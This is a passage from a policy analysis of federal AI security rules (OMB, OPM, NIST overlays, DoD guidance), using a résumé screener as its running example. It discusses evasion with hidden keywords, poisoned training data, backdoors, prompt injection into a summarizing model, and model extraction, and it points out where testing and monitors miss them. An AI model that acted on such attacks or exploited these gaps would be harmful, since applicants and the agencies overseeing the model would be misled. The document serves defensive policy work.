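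OMB tells agencies to identify the expected benefits of an AI system and to develop pre-deployment testing and risk-reduction plans that "reflect expected real-world outcomes". It doesn't set a minimum accuracy or number of test cases. The more specific 2024 rule, which Friedler and Selbst reprint, called for test conditions that mirrored actual use as closely as possible. It barred agencies from using the AI unless the results showed that it would bring the expected benefits with its risks sufficiently reduced. M-25-21 still requires an agency to stop using AI if it can't properly reduce the risks, but doesn't specify what result would show that.

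An ordinary accuracy test can meet the rule and miss an attack. Suppose 5,000 people apply for a job, the agency interviews the 50 with the highest scores, and 10 applicants have found wording that always puts them at the top. Those 10 get a fifth of the interviews, but they are only 0.2 percent of the applicants, so a test on 1,000 résumés from a similar pool would contain about two like theirs. If the screener misjudges 10 percent of résumés even without the attack, the measured error rate will typically vary by about one percentage point by chance. The attack adds at most 0.2 points, so the agency would see nothing unusual in the overall error rate.

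OMB lists this kind of attack in an appendix section on how risks arise, as "adversarial evasion or manipulation" of AI, such as someone deliberately causing a model to misclassify an input. But none of the seven practices calls for trying such an attack. Only the monitoring practice mentions security, and it applies after deployment and where feasible. An agency could reasonably read "expected real-world outcomes" to include cheating by applicants, since people already tailor their résumés to the job, but it could also complete all seven practices without testing a manipulated résumé.

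Agencies often buy AI without getting access to the model, its code or its data. When that happens, OMB requires other methods of testing, such as sending queries to the service and examining the outputs, or giving the vendor evaluation data and getting the results back. Querying is the better way to test resistance to attack, because the tester can change a résumé, look at the new score and try again, much as a real attacker would. A tester who sends the vendor a batch of résumés gets one set of results and has to trust that the vendor ran the test properly. Simulating an attack that adapts to each result would require repeating that exchange many times.

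A vendor that receives the test data could train its model on it, which would make the model look better than it is. OMB recommends that agencies check for this when they buy AI. The test data may also be sensitive, because a realistic test of the screener needs real résumés and managers' ratings. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that OMB gives no specific guidance on how to avoid exposing sensitive data during such tests. Experts on GAO's panel added that it can be hard to measure a model's performance without sensitive data.

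### What can fall between the two approvals

Suppose an applicant hides keywords in a résumé to raise its score. A security assessor could confirm that the screener's access controls, logs and scans work as planned, and leave the quality of the scores to the hiring office. The hiring office could confirm that the scores agree with managers' ratings, and leave deliberate attacks to the security staff. Both could do their assigned work well without anyone testing whether hidden keywords change the scores.

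Poisoned training data is even easier to miss. The contractor's computers, where someone could have planted a backdoor, are outside the screener's authorization boundary, so the ATO assessors don't examine them. For the second approval, OMB's definition of the risks from using AI excludes risks to the security of training data. The impact assessment must still describe how the contractor collected and prepared the data and whether it suits the purpose, but a few hundred poisoned résumés could pass both that review and the accuracy test. OMB encourages but doesn't require agencies to document the origin of training data for AI they buy.

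Leaks of training data get somewhat more attention. OMB says agencies should assess whether a model may reveal sensitive details of its training data, and the impact assessment must address privacy. But the memorandum doesn't tell agencies to test for membership inference or data extraction.

OMB lets each agency decide whether to join the two processes. It told agencies to update their cybersecurity policies, including their rules on authorizing AI systems, within 270 days, and large agencies must have cybersecurity officials on their AI governance boards. To join the processes, the authorizing official for the screener could require an adversarial test as a condition of the ATO and send the results to the reviewer of the impact assessment.

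### The 2026 guidance on hiring

If the screener isn't high-impact, even the seven practices don't apply. In its August 27, 2026, guidance on AI in hiring, OPM considers several uses generally not high-impact, including drafting job announcements, summarizing candidates and helping officials check whether applicants meet the minimum qualifications. It reasons that when an official independently reviews the evidence and reaches a conclusion, the official's judgment, not the AI's output, justifies the decision. OPM consulted OMB but says its assessments are not OMB determinations, so each agency must still decide for itself.

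OPM's conditions are stricter for tools that score or rank people. Each score must be traceable to the applicant's answers and to specific parts of the crediting plan, the agency's scoring guide for the job. An official must be able to check how the tool produced the score. Otherwise the score is probably a principal basis for the decision, even if a human certifies it, and the agency should treat the use as high-impact.

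The résumé screener doesn't meet these conditions. The contractor trained it to predict managers' ratings, and there is no crediting plan to trace a score to. A linear version would show which words raised a score, but those words might have nothing to do with the job's requirements. Staff also start with the highest scores, so if they run out of time, nobody reads the applications at the bottom, and those applicants get no independent judgment. Under OPM's reasoning, the agency should treat the screener as high-impact.

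The agency might instead buy a language model that summarizes each application. OPM would generally not consider this high-impact if the summary points to the underlying documents and an official reviews the whole application before deciding. An applicant could still use prompt injection to get a flattering summary, but an official who read the original carefully could notice that the praise had no support. OPM's safeguard therefore depends on officials actually reading the applications. At 15 minutes each, 5,000 applications would take 1,250 hours, and the agency bought the tool because its staff didn't have that time. If officials approve the AI's output without that review, OPM says the agency must treat the use as high-impact. The file would therefore have to show whether officials reviewed the applications carefully or just signed off.

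Even when a use isn't high-impact, agencies must verify that AI-assisted steps apply veterans' preference correctly, are accessible to people with disabilities, and keep applicant data in authorized tools. They must also keep auditable records and give applicants a way to seek reconsideration. These requirements don't include a test with a manipulated résumé.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called the guidance generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. But he objected to its treatment of applicant evaluation because a tool can strongly affect who gets a job and still escape the minimum practices, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The high-impact label also affects security. If the agency decides the summary tool is not high-impact, M-25-21 requires no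 pre-deployment test and no monitoring for security problems, and any test of the tool's resistance to prompt injection has to come from the ATO.

### Privacy, notice and the cost of compliance

GAO found gaps in how OMB's guidance addresses privacy. It convened 12 experts, who named 13 challenges in protecting privacy when organizations use AI. Of the ten that GAO judged OMB could reasonably address, the guidance fully addressed two and partly addressed eight. For instance, OMB tells agencies to update their privacy policies for AI but doesn't list the privacy risks they should consider. GAO recommended that OMB fill the gaps through new guidance or by helping agencies share information. OMB had no comments on the draft report. The experts also suggested red teaming, but warned that it usually looks for security flaws and can miss subtler privacy problems.

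Friedler and Selbst approve of the basic design of M-25-21, which keeps most of the 2024 structure, including the duty to stop using AI that doesn't comply. They object that OMB removed the requirements to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and to let people opt out. The lack of notice weakens the right to appeal, since a rejected applicant who doesn't know that a model scored the résumé has little reason to ask for a human review of the score. They also criticize the instruction to make "appropriate mitigations" as too vague, because an agency can claim to have followed it while doing very little.

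In the 2024 inventories, two agencies following the same rules reported AI risks very differently. Veterans Affairs described several specific dangers of a model that predicts veterans' risk of suicide and disclosed that the model's performance was declining. The Justice Department entered "None" for key risks on every deployed use it had to assess, including a gunshot detection system with well-known accuracy problems.

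Other officials want faster adoption. In OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, the agency's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard and that federal hiring takes 87 days on average. OMB's Eric Ueland has complained that slow purchasing and security processes leave agencies with outdated technology, FedScoop reported. Nick Polk, who heads OMB's federal cybersecurity branch, told a conference that compliance bottlenecks were delaying AI-powered cyber defenses, according to MeriTalk. Those delays create a security risk themselves. An FBI official at the same event cited data showing that the fastest intrusions now take minutes instead of days.

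Ueland and Polk were talking about purchasing and security approvals in general, so their remarks are weak evidence that the seven practices hold agencies back. OPM's evidence is more direct, but it comes from conversations with agencies and concerns one field. Brookings interviewed federal technologists and found other obstacles, including a shortage of skilled staff, rigid budgets and a culture that discourages risk. Where paperwork is the problem, M-25-21 already offers some relief, because OMB tells agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. An agency that screens applicants for 40 kinds of job could reuse much of one impact assessment and one set of attack tests, and focus on how the jobs differ.

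## Fitting the federal control catalogue to AI

The agency has to find security controls that protect the résumé screener from doctored résumés and poisoned training data. NIST wrote nearly all of the about 1,000 controls and enhancements in SP 800-53 with ordinary software, networks and buildings in mind. Since August 2025, it has been working on overlays that identify the controls that matter for AI and explain how to apply them. NIST called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until October 20, 2026, when it changed the name to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) to follow the president's September order.

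NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five use cases: generative AI such as chat assistants, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents working together, and developers building models. NIST (2026) plans to cover them in a series of interagency reports (IRs).

| Report | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as the résumé screener |
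| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI, such as a tool that summarizes documents |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers |
| IR 8605D | AI agents, alone or in groups |

NIST is behind schedule on the overlays. It first aimed to release a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it moved the target for IR 8605 and IR 8605A to the third fiscal quarter, which ended on June 30. In early December, the newest document on the project page was still January's annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Agencies will not have to use the overlays unless another rule requires it.

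The January outline is therefore the best evidence of what the overlays will look like. NIST prepared it for discussion at a workshop, and any of its wording may change. It contains detailed drafts of 11 controls and lists 48 more that NIST might include.

### From attacks to controls

NIST assumes that AI needs largely the same controls as other software. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) describes a four-step method in which an agency identifies its use case, assesses the security risks that AI adds, chooses and tailors controls to manage those risks, and compares them with the controls it already has.

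The worked example is model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the model itself. The candidate controls include file integrity checks, input validation, supply chain controls and least privilege (AC-6), which limits each account to the access it needs. When it makes the comparison in the last step, the résumé screener's agency might find that it strictly controls access to its own databases but has never asked who can edit the contractor's training data.

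NIST builds the overlays by matching the attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues to controls in SP 800-53. It assumes the agency has rated its system as moderate-impact and already runs the moderate baseline, which has 287 controls. NIST then tailors the controls to the use case. Five of the 11 drafted controls are already in the moderate baseline, and for these, tailoring means explaining how they apply to AI. The other six are enhancements in neither the moderate nor the high baseline, so an agency would normally have no reason to apply them.

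The moderate assumption suits the screener, but it has two weaknesses. A public chatbot that an agency rates as low-impact would lack some of the controls that the overlay builds on, including AC-6. An impact rating also doesn't measure how easily someone could attack the model. A model that predicts equipment failures from an agency's own sensors and one that reads strangers' résumés can both be moderate-impact, but only the résumé model takes input from people with a motive to cheat. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption. At its January workshop, it asked participants whether the moderate baseline adequately captures the risks of AI and what it should use instead, according to the slides in *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026).

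The outline's two use cases are equipment maintenance and résumé screening. In NIST's version of résumé screening, a model hosted by the agency or a cloud provider predicts which candidates will succeed and automates the first round of screening. The agency then updates the model after interviews and hires. The drafted controls do not address a side effect of this update. The agency interviews only people whom the model ranked highly, so it never learns how the others would have done, and retraining can't correct the model's mistakes about them. If applicants find wording that gets them interviews, their records also enter the next round of training. Interviewers may correct the error by marking them down, but only if those applicants turn out to be weak.

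### What an assessor would be checking

The control text of an SP 800-53 entry sets out what the agency must do, with blanks, called parameters, for the agency or an overlay to fill in. A discussion section explains the control's purpose and gives examples but adds no requirements. NIST's companion volume, SP 800-53A, breaks the control text into points for assessors to verify by examining documents, interviewing staff or testing the system. The assessor marks each point as satisfied or not.

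NIST can adapt a control by changing its text, its parameters or its discussion. The outline changes the discussion for all 11 controls, a parameter for only one (RA-5), and the control text for none. Pillitteri and Vassilev listed guidelines "that can be consistently assessed" among the needs the project should meet. But an assessor following SP 800-53A would check almost the same points with the overlay as without it, and two assessors could reasonably disagree about how much weight to give the new discussion.

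**RA-5 (vulnerability scanning)** requires an agency to scan its systems for vulnerabilities at set intervals and whenever a newly reported one might affect them, and to fix real problems within a set time. For AI systems, NIST says agencies should scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or data pipeline, and at further intervals they choose based on risk. NIST also asks agencies to consider how to extend their scanning tools to machine-learning frameworks, specialized libraries and model files.

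An assessor can check whether scans happened on time. If the contractor delivered new weights on March 3 and the agency considers that a significant change, there should be a scan report from about that date. The scan can find outdated libraries in the software around the model, and some tools can detect code hidden in a weights file, which certain file formats allow to run when the software loads the file. But scanners mostly look for flaws already listed in databases, and no database lists a résumé screener's tendency to overrate people who add 50 keywords. The screener could therefore pass every scan and still be easy to fool.

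**CM-4 (impact analysis)** requires an agency to analyze how a change to a system could affect security and privacy before making it. NIST points out that minor configuration changes can significantly alter what a model does, so it extends the analysis to libraries, the data pipeline and the model's behavior.

This is one of the most useful additions in the outline, because it would make someone examine the model before the agency replaces its weights. An assessor can easily check that each change has a written analysis, but judging the analysis is harder because NIST doesn't specify a test. The agency could write only "no significant change in behavior expected" and still have a document to show. It could also run the old and new weights on the same 1,000 résumés and count how many of the top 50 applicants change. If 12 of them do, the agency should explain why. An overlay could require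 such a comparison in one sentence of control text.

**SA-15(1), quality metrics.** This enhancement requires a developer to define quality metrics at the start of development and to provide evidence at agreed times that the product meets them. In the draft, NIST suggests that the metrics can include benchmarks for resilience against known attacks, and says it does not expect agencies to deploy models that miss their metrics.

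That is the closest the outline comes to a pass mark, which OMB's testing rule lacks. It is also the easiest of the additions to check, as long as the agency picks a number. For example, a contract could require testers to add up to 50 keywords to each of 500 middling résumés, and specify that the model fails if more than 10 of those résumés reach the top 1 percent. The assessor would then only have to read the test report. If the contract just requires "resilience", the assessor has nothing to compare the report with.

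SA-15(1) applies to the developer, so it covers work on the contractor's computers, which are outside the authorization boundary. NIST assumes that the metrics are the same whether the training happens inside the agency or at a vendor. This assumption works for a screener that a contractor builds to order, but an agency that buys a finished commercial model can't set metrics at the start of development and must choose among those the vendor measured. The metrics are also limited to "known attack types", and defenses that stop known attacks often fail against attackers who adapt.

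**SC-7(10)**, the enhancement on exfiltration, requires agencies that apply it to prevent people from moving information out of the system without permission, and to test their protections at set intervals. In a typical test, someone tries to send a file of personnel records out through the firewall. For AI, NIST extends the enhancement to information about the model and its training data that leaks through ordinary use. It suggests testing whether an attacker can plant data that helps to extract more, and lets agencies set the frequency of tests by how sensitive the data is.

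The extension addresses a real problem that the usual tools don't detect. The 1,001 queries needed to copy the linear screener would all be ordinary requests for a score, and their volume would not look suspicious because the agency scores 5,000 résumés for a single job. An assessor could confirm that the agency ran an exfiltration test without learning whether anyone had tried to copy the model. NIST explains why the tests matter by quoting a sentence from the taxonomy about attackers who already know part of what they want to extract. That sentence comes from the chapter on generative AI, so it is of limited help to an agency testing a model that returns only a number.

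### Are hostile inputs like SQL injection?

The last of the five controls, SI-3(8), normally applies to operating systems. The agency lists forbidden commands, and software monitors the kernel, the core of the operating system, for them. When the software detects one, it warns someone, records the command or blocks it. An assessor can test this by running a forbidden command on a test machine.

In the draft, NIST applies the idea to the model's inputs instead of the kernel. The software that takes in data should check for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". NIST adds that even a command that can't run may be an attempt to provoke a response that the attacker can use to refine the next one.

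The comparison holds for the code around the screener, which opens files from strangers, converts them to text and stores the results in a database. An attacker may try to insert a command at any of those steps. Checking for such commands is familiar work and worth doing, as is logging the failed attempts.

It fails at the model. SQL is a formal language with a fixed grammar, so a program can work out whether text would run as a command. An evasion attack on the screener contains no command, only words such as "leadership" and "budget" that carry high weights, so a filter would let that résumé through. The filter might also stop an honest applicant for a database job who lists SQL commands as experience.

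Language models are a closer match, because a sentence in a résumé can work as an instruction. But any sentence might, and no grammar separates instructions from descriptions. NIST has also chosen the weaker of the two defenses against SQL injection, which is filtering out hostile queries. Filters have always missed some, because attackers rewrite the query until it gets through. The stronger defense, sending commands and data separately, isn't available for current language models.

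An assessor could upload a test résumé containing a SQL command, see an alert and mark SI-3(8) as satisfied. NIST says the control addresses model poisoning, but the draft text mostly describes people probing the model through its inputs. Someone who wanted to poison the résumé screener's weights would be more likely to do it through the contractor.

### Which attacks the drafted controls reduce

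NIST tags each drafted control with identification numbers from the attack taxonomy. Reading the tags in reverse shows how much protection each attack receives.

| Attack | Drafted controls tagged with it | Effect on the résumé screener |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | CM-4, SA-11(2), SA-15(1), SA-15(8) | None blocks a doctored résumé; a strict metric could keep a weak model out of use |
| Availability poisoning | AC-6, SA-11(2) | Fewer people can alter the training data |
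| Targeted poisoning | CM-2, RA-5 | The agency records which data and software it used, and scans the software |
| Backdoor poisoning | None | AC-6 would still help against an insider |
| Model poisoning | AC-6, CM-2, RA-5, SA-11(2), SI-3(8) | Fewer people can replace the weights |
| Model extraction | SC-5(3), SC-7(10), SI-4(2) | Unusual querying may set off an alert |
| Membership inference | SC-7(10) | The agency tests for leaks |

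AC-6 does the most to limit an attack. NIST suggests giving the training pipeline, the serving software and the monitoring tools separate identities, and limiting each to the datasets and model files it needs. At the contractor, the account that trains the screener could then read the managers' ratings but not change them, so an insider who wanted to plant a backdoor would have to take over a second account. This ordinary access control works because an insider can't poison the data without access that an administrator can refuse.

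An applicant who doctors a résumé needs no access beyond the application form. The four controls tagged with evasion call for the agency or developer to analyze changes, model threats, set metrics and reuse lessons from earlier systems. Only the metrics could keep a vulnerable model from going into service, and only if the agency sets a strict one. The same problem arises wherever an attacker uses the system in the ordinary way. AC-6 (least privilege) also doesn't restrict applicants whose résumés become training data.

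The drafted controls for model extraction mostly produce alerts. SI-4(2) requires automated tools that analyze events in close to real time, and NIST writes that such tools identify attempts at poisoning and evasion but doesn't explain how. In November 2026, ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reported that participants in a NIST workshop warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss changes in a model's behavior. NIST tags SC-5(3), a control for detecting denial-of-service attacks, only for model extraction, although much of its text for the control concerns corrupted data and a model that overloads itself by retraining without limit. The tags are therefore a weak guide for an agency looking for controls against a particular attack.

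Some of the 48 further candidates would fill gaps, including provenance (SR-4), output filtering (SI-15), fail-safe procedures (SI-17) and penetration testing (CA-8), in which testers deliberately attack the system. The moderate baseline leaves out penetration testing. One of the simplest improvements would use SI-7, which is already in that baseline and requires tools that detect unauthorized changes to the software and information an agency lists. An overlay could add the model's weights file and training data to that list. Assessors could then alter a copy of the weights file and check whether the tool detects the change.

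Other candidates would need rewording. SI-19(6), on differential privacy, calls for adding random noise to results before reporting them. An agency might read this as an instruction to add noise to the screener's scores, which would scramble the ranking. The usual way to protect people in the training data is to add noise during training. A few candidates, such as automatic voltage controls for power equipment, seem to have little to do with AI. NIST asked workshop participants whether its list was too long, and whether there was a "magic number" of controls beyond which an overlay becomes too unwieldy to use.

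### Extending the catalogue or starting again

NIST chose to extend the catalogue partly in response to stakeholders. Its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for public working sessions on a related project, reports that they have consistently opposed creating something new for AI security. Agencies already have staff, contracts and software built around SP 800-53, and assessors who know how to use it. Much of an AI system is also ordinary from a security standpoint. NIST gives the example of encrypting model weights, which is no different from encrypting other stored data.

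Some commenters on the same project took the opposing view, arguing that language models involve prompt attacks, theft of weights and training-data risks that go beyond standard controls. They worried that the stock phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" obscures where AI changes the risk. NIST has conceded a similar problem with incident response, writing that procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported in November 2026. It still decided to update its existing incident guide rather than replace it.

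The catalogue's yes-or-no assessments are a deeper mismatch with AI than its missing topics. An assessor decides whether each point in a control is satisfied, but a model's resistance to attack is a matter of degree. If doctored résumés fool the screener 4 percent of the time, someone has to decide whether that is good enough. A new framework could center on measured failure rates, with limits that depend on what the model does. The catalogue was not designed that way, but it can turn a rate into a yes-or-no question once somebody sets the limit, as it does with quality metrics.

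A new framework would not solve the technical problems. Nobody knows how to make a screener immune to added keywords, for example. Agencies would also have to run the new process alongside the old one, because the screener's database and sign-on software would still need the usual controls. Extending the catalogue looks like the better choice for most of the system. The case for it would be stronger if NIST put its AI requirements into control text and parameters, where assessors have to check them. NIST can do this, since overlays may modify control text and NIST added new items to the catalogue itself in 2025.

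NIST had not released a draft of any overlay 16 months after announcing the project, which weakens the argument that building on existing controls is quicker than inventing new ones. NIST has also left open where any missing controls should go. It asked the January workshop whether to put them in an overlay, in SP 800-53 itself or in companion documents, and how to keep the catalogue stable while AI changes so fast. Whether NIST extends existing controls or creates new ones, it could use one proposal from the comments, which is to agree on minimum standards for a few specific things, including monitoring data, provenance records, and tests that a system must pass before it returns to service after an incident.

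### The Cyber AI Profile and the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST has two other documents that agencies may confuse with the overlays. The Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) to AI. The CSF lists desired security outcomes for a whole organization, such as knowing what hardware and software it has, and organizations use it to plan and explain their security programs. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) covers AI risks more broadly, including bias, safety and a lack of transparency. Despite its name, it is separate from the Risk Management Framework that leads to an ATO. NIST says the two frameworks can be used together.

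| Document | What it provides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control overlays (IR 8605 series) | Security controls for one kind of AI system | Outline from January 2026; no public draft listed |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Security outcomes for a whole organization | Preliminary draft from December 2025; at last report, NIST was reviewing comments |
| AI RMF | Voluntary methods for managing all kinds of AI risk | Version 1.0 published in 2023; NIST was planning a cybersecurity profile for it in September 2025 |

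For the résumé screener, the agency's chief information security officer might use the Cyber AI Profile to decide that the agency needs a list of every model it runs. The screener's owner would use the overlay to decide how often to scan the serving software. The hiring office could use the AI RMF to plan how to check whether the model scores some groups of applicants less accurately than others, a problem the overlay covers only briefly.

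*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into three areas: securing AI systems, using AI to defend networks, and resisting attackers who use AI. The overlays cover only the first. For each outcome in the CSF, the preliminary draft adds AI-specific considerations and a priority from 1 to 3.

The draft drew more than 1,400 comments, many of them about those priorities. NIST now prefers to drop them. It argues that a hospital and a retailer will have different priorities, that the rankings could clash with those in other CSF profiles, and that they would quickly go out of date. These are fair points, but security chiefs had wanted the priorities. Slides from NIST's January workshop record that they were already fully occupied with day-to-day operations and "could benefit from prioritization". NIST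 also wants to replace "standard cybersecurity practices apply" with a statement that it identified no considerations specific to AI. This mostly changes the wording, because under NIST's preferred definition of the new phrase, an organization's existing security program is still sufficient in those cases.

NIST held three working sessions on the profile in April and May 2026. It had planned to release a fuller public draft that year, but in mid-November its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

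The AI RMF is the oldest of the three documents and the only finished one. Its planned cybersecurity profile is separate from the Cyber AI Profile. In September 2025, according to Pillitteri and Vassilev, the next step was to draft a concept note. NIST reported that participants in the January 2026 workshop described testing AI systems as a common difficulty and discussed performance metrics, certifications and benchmarks as ways to help. Participants also asked NIST not to make the Cyber AI Profile too specific, so that it would remain usable as the technology changes. That leaves the detailed instructions to the overlays.

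## How the Defense Department assesses a model before authorization

The Defense Department first published advice on fitting security controls to AI in July 2024, a year before NIST announced its overlays. The current version, the *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, is dated July 14, 2025. It applies to every AI system the department uses, including those that contractors run for it. Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War, which appears on its newer documents.

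The department uses the same seven-step framework as civilian agencies, but it rates all its systems under CNSSI 1253, whether or not they are national security systems. If the Navy wanted to use the résumé screener for its civilian jobs, the screener would keep three separate ratings, so the Navy could choose lighter controls against outages than a civilian agency would.

### The host needs an ATO and the model does not

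The department divides an AI system into the model and the infrastructure layer, which consists of the computers, storage, network and services that host and protect the model. The infrastructure layer has an authorization boundary and needs an ATO. The model doesn't need an ATO because the department treats it as a component, like a single device or software product.

Components go through a process called Assess Only. Assessors check the component against the relevant controls, but no official authorizes it separately. For models, the department uses a version called Assess and Incorporate, in which the results are added to the authorization package of the system that will host the model. The authorizing official then makes one decision about the whole system.

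There is a good case for authorizing systems rather than individual models. A file of weights can't do anything until software loads it, so its risk depends on the system that runs it. For example, a screening model that only three clerks can query is much harder to copy than the same model on a public website. Several programs can also reuse the evidence about one model, and the department wants models kept in a secure repository for that purpose. The drawback is that no official authorizes the model itself, so if 20 systems use it, 20 officials can review the same evidence and reach different conclusions.

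The detailed instructions for Assess and Incorporate are on a department website that requires a government smart card, so outsiders, including companies that have never worked for the department, have to rely largely on the public guide.

### From training to the authorizing official

Before the Navy signs a contract for the screener, its cybersecurity staff should help write the security requirements. The project team also starts a data security plan, which might cover who can read or change the old résumés and the managers' ratings.

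The contractor then trains the model in an environment that has its own authorization, unlike the one in the civilian example. An insider who wanted to plant a backdoor would have to get past access controls and logs that an assessor had reviewed. This protection is weaker for a commercial language model that a company trained before the department bought it. The department holds suppliers to the same security standards as the organization using the system, but if training ended before the contract began, an assessor can inspect little besides the company's records.

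After training, the team scans the model and its software for known vulnerabilities, fixes what it finds and tests the model's performance. If a scan of the hosting software finds a high or critical vulnerability, administrators fix it and data scientists test the model again, in case the fix changed the model's behavior. For example, a new version of a numerical library might round numbers differently and so change the order of applicants with nearly equal scores.

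The evidence comes from all of these stages.

| Evidence | For the résumé screener | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition source | The contractor's name and the contract documents | Tampering by one of the contractor's employees |
| Training background | Which years of résumés and ratings the contractor used | Poisoned records with accurate paperwork |
| Scan results | Known flaws in the libraries and serving software | The model's tendency to overrate certain words |
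| Test results | How often scores agree with managers' ratings | Doctored résumés, unless someone tests them |
| Change records | Who replaced the weights, when and why | The effect of the change, unless someone measures it |

The department also expects a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. The team adds all of this, along with its recommended impact ratings for the model, to the infrastructure layer's package. A security control assessor reviews the package and sends it to the authorizing official for a decision. Much earlier in the process, the data scientists are supposed to ask the official what the model must show at each checkpoint to move to the next stage.

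If the team can't fix a high or critical finding before deployment, the official can refuse authorization or go ahead, justifying the decision and describing the remaining risks in the POA&M. This is stricter than NIST's rule, which requires no POA&M entry for an accepted weakness. But the department's rule depends on scan results, so it wouldn't cover the screener's vulnerability to invisible keywords. The department also wants risks that arise from tailoring the controls to be "tracked and closed", but a vulnerability like that one may be impossible to close.

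### Servers, clouds, weapons and edge devices

The model's own assessment is the same wherever it runs. The host's approval varies.

| Where the model runs | How the host gets approval | Where the model's evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| Servers the department owns | The full seven-step framework | The server system's package |
| Cloud | The department's security requirements for cloud computing | The cloud system's package |
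| Weapon, including an autonomous vehicle | The full framework, plus security requirements for control systems and the policy on autonomous weapons | The weapon system's package |
| Edge device, a small computer in the field | Its own authorization, or Assess Only as part of a larger system | The package that covers the device |

For cloud services, the approval also depends on how sensitive the data is. A FedRAMP authorization is enough for public information, which the department classifies as Impact Level 2. The Navy's résumés aren't public, so the cloud provider would have to meet additional Defense requirements, usually at Impact Level 4. The Navy's official could then build on a provisional authorization from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's computing.

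An edge device and the model it runs may both lack their own authorizations. Suppose a small camera on a base fence runs a model that recognizes vehicles. If the department treats the camera as a component of the base's surveillance system, the evidence for both the camera and the model goes into that system's authorization package. The official who signs may be responsible for hundreds of cameras and have only a few pages on the model inside them. The department sensibly wants the official to consider the cybersecurity risks to the mission as a whole, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine the model closely.

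Weapons programs must follow both the same framework and the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for a different kind of testing. The department treats the point at which a model stops learning as a matter of operational risk. A model that keeps learning in the field is no longer the one the assessor reviewed, so a program that allows this must rely more on configuration management and monitoring.

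### What the guide's tables map

An appendix has two tables for each of four phases: design and acquisition, development, deployment and use, and monitoring. One table pairs threats, drawn largely from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, with general descriptions of the defenses. The other lists controls and marks whether each is a priority for the infrastructure layer, the model or both. The main change in version 2 was to add controls for assessing models.

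The development list has about 200 controls and enhancements, and the list for deployment and use has about 120. The development list includes penetration testing (CA-8), which NIST's moderate baseline doesn't require, and applies it to the model as well as its host. The lists also call for provenance records, input validation and output filtering.

The department links threats to controls only loosely. For deployment and use, it lists 23 threats, including evasion, model extraction and denial of service, and pairs them all with one paragraph about configuration, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. It doesn't match individual threats to individual controls. A program worried about doctored résumés can at least look up evasion using the tags in NIST's January outline, but a Defense program has to work out for itself which of the 120 controls would help.

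Many of the controls marked for the model, such as limits on failed login attempts, an emergency power shutoff and the use of government smart cards, also make little sense for a file of numbers. The host can supply these, and the department encourages programs to let the model inherit controls from the infrastructure layer. But a program could then fill most of the model's column with safeguards that protect the server, and its package would look thorough even if nobody had tested how the model behaves under attack. The development list also includes all 33 enhancements to SA-8, the control on engineering principles. One of them is reduced complexity, which is hard to achieve in a neural network with billions of weights.

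### How much evidence is enough

The guide is advisory, and each part of the department may choose how to carry out the underlying requirements. The system must still be authorized, but the program decides which of the listed controls are appropriate and feasible and records its reasons for the authorizing official. The department says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to what cybersecurity criteria are sufficient. The evidence only has to support the official's "reasonable acceptance" of the defenses and the remaining risk.

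Suppose the Navy and the Army each buy the screener. The Navy's official asks for vulnerability scans and an accuracy test. The Army's official asks for the same and also limits how many doctored résumés may reach the top of the ranking. The screener could pass at the Navy and fail at the Army, even though both officials followed the guide. The department wants its organizations to reuse each other's evidence, but the Navy's package wouldn't show whether the screener meets the Army's limit.

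The department also says that authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance metrics should inform their decisions. Separating performance from security is reasonable for most software, but the two overlap in a model. If a model gives a doctored résumé a high score, that is both an error and a successful attack. As with the two civilian approvals, authorizing officials and the department's Chief Digital and AI Office, whose Responsible AI Toolkit covers performance, could each leave such cases to the other.

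The department allows this flexibility because its AI systems range from office assistants to weapons and its organizations may set their own tolerance for risk. Its chief information office also expects to keep revising the advice as the technology changes. In 2024 David McKeown, then the department's chief information security officer, described his office's AI overlay as less "prescriptive" than its others and "a little bit more vague", but "a start", Federal News Network reported. He told the same forum that people "already despise" the department's compliance guidance and that the department did not want to be "'no' people" about AI, according to MeriTalk.

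Vague criteria can also slow approvals. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that companies new to military work lose the most time early in the ATO process. Program managers and vendors often don't know which official can authorize their system or which controls that official considers critical, and Carroll recommends that agencies publish both. She found no baseline data on how long approvals take, overall or at any stage, so it is hard to tell whether looser or stricter rules would speed them up.

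The department could set a minimum list of evidence and still keep the flexibility McKeown wanted. It could require every package to include the results of an attack on the model and let each official decide what attack success rate to accept. The Army could then reuse the Navy's test even if it accepted a different rate.

### What Congress ordered in section 1512

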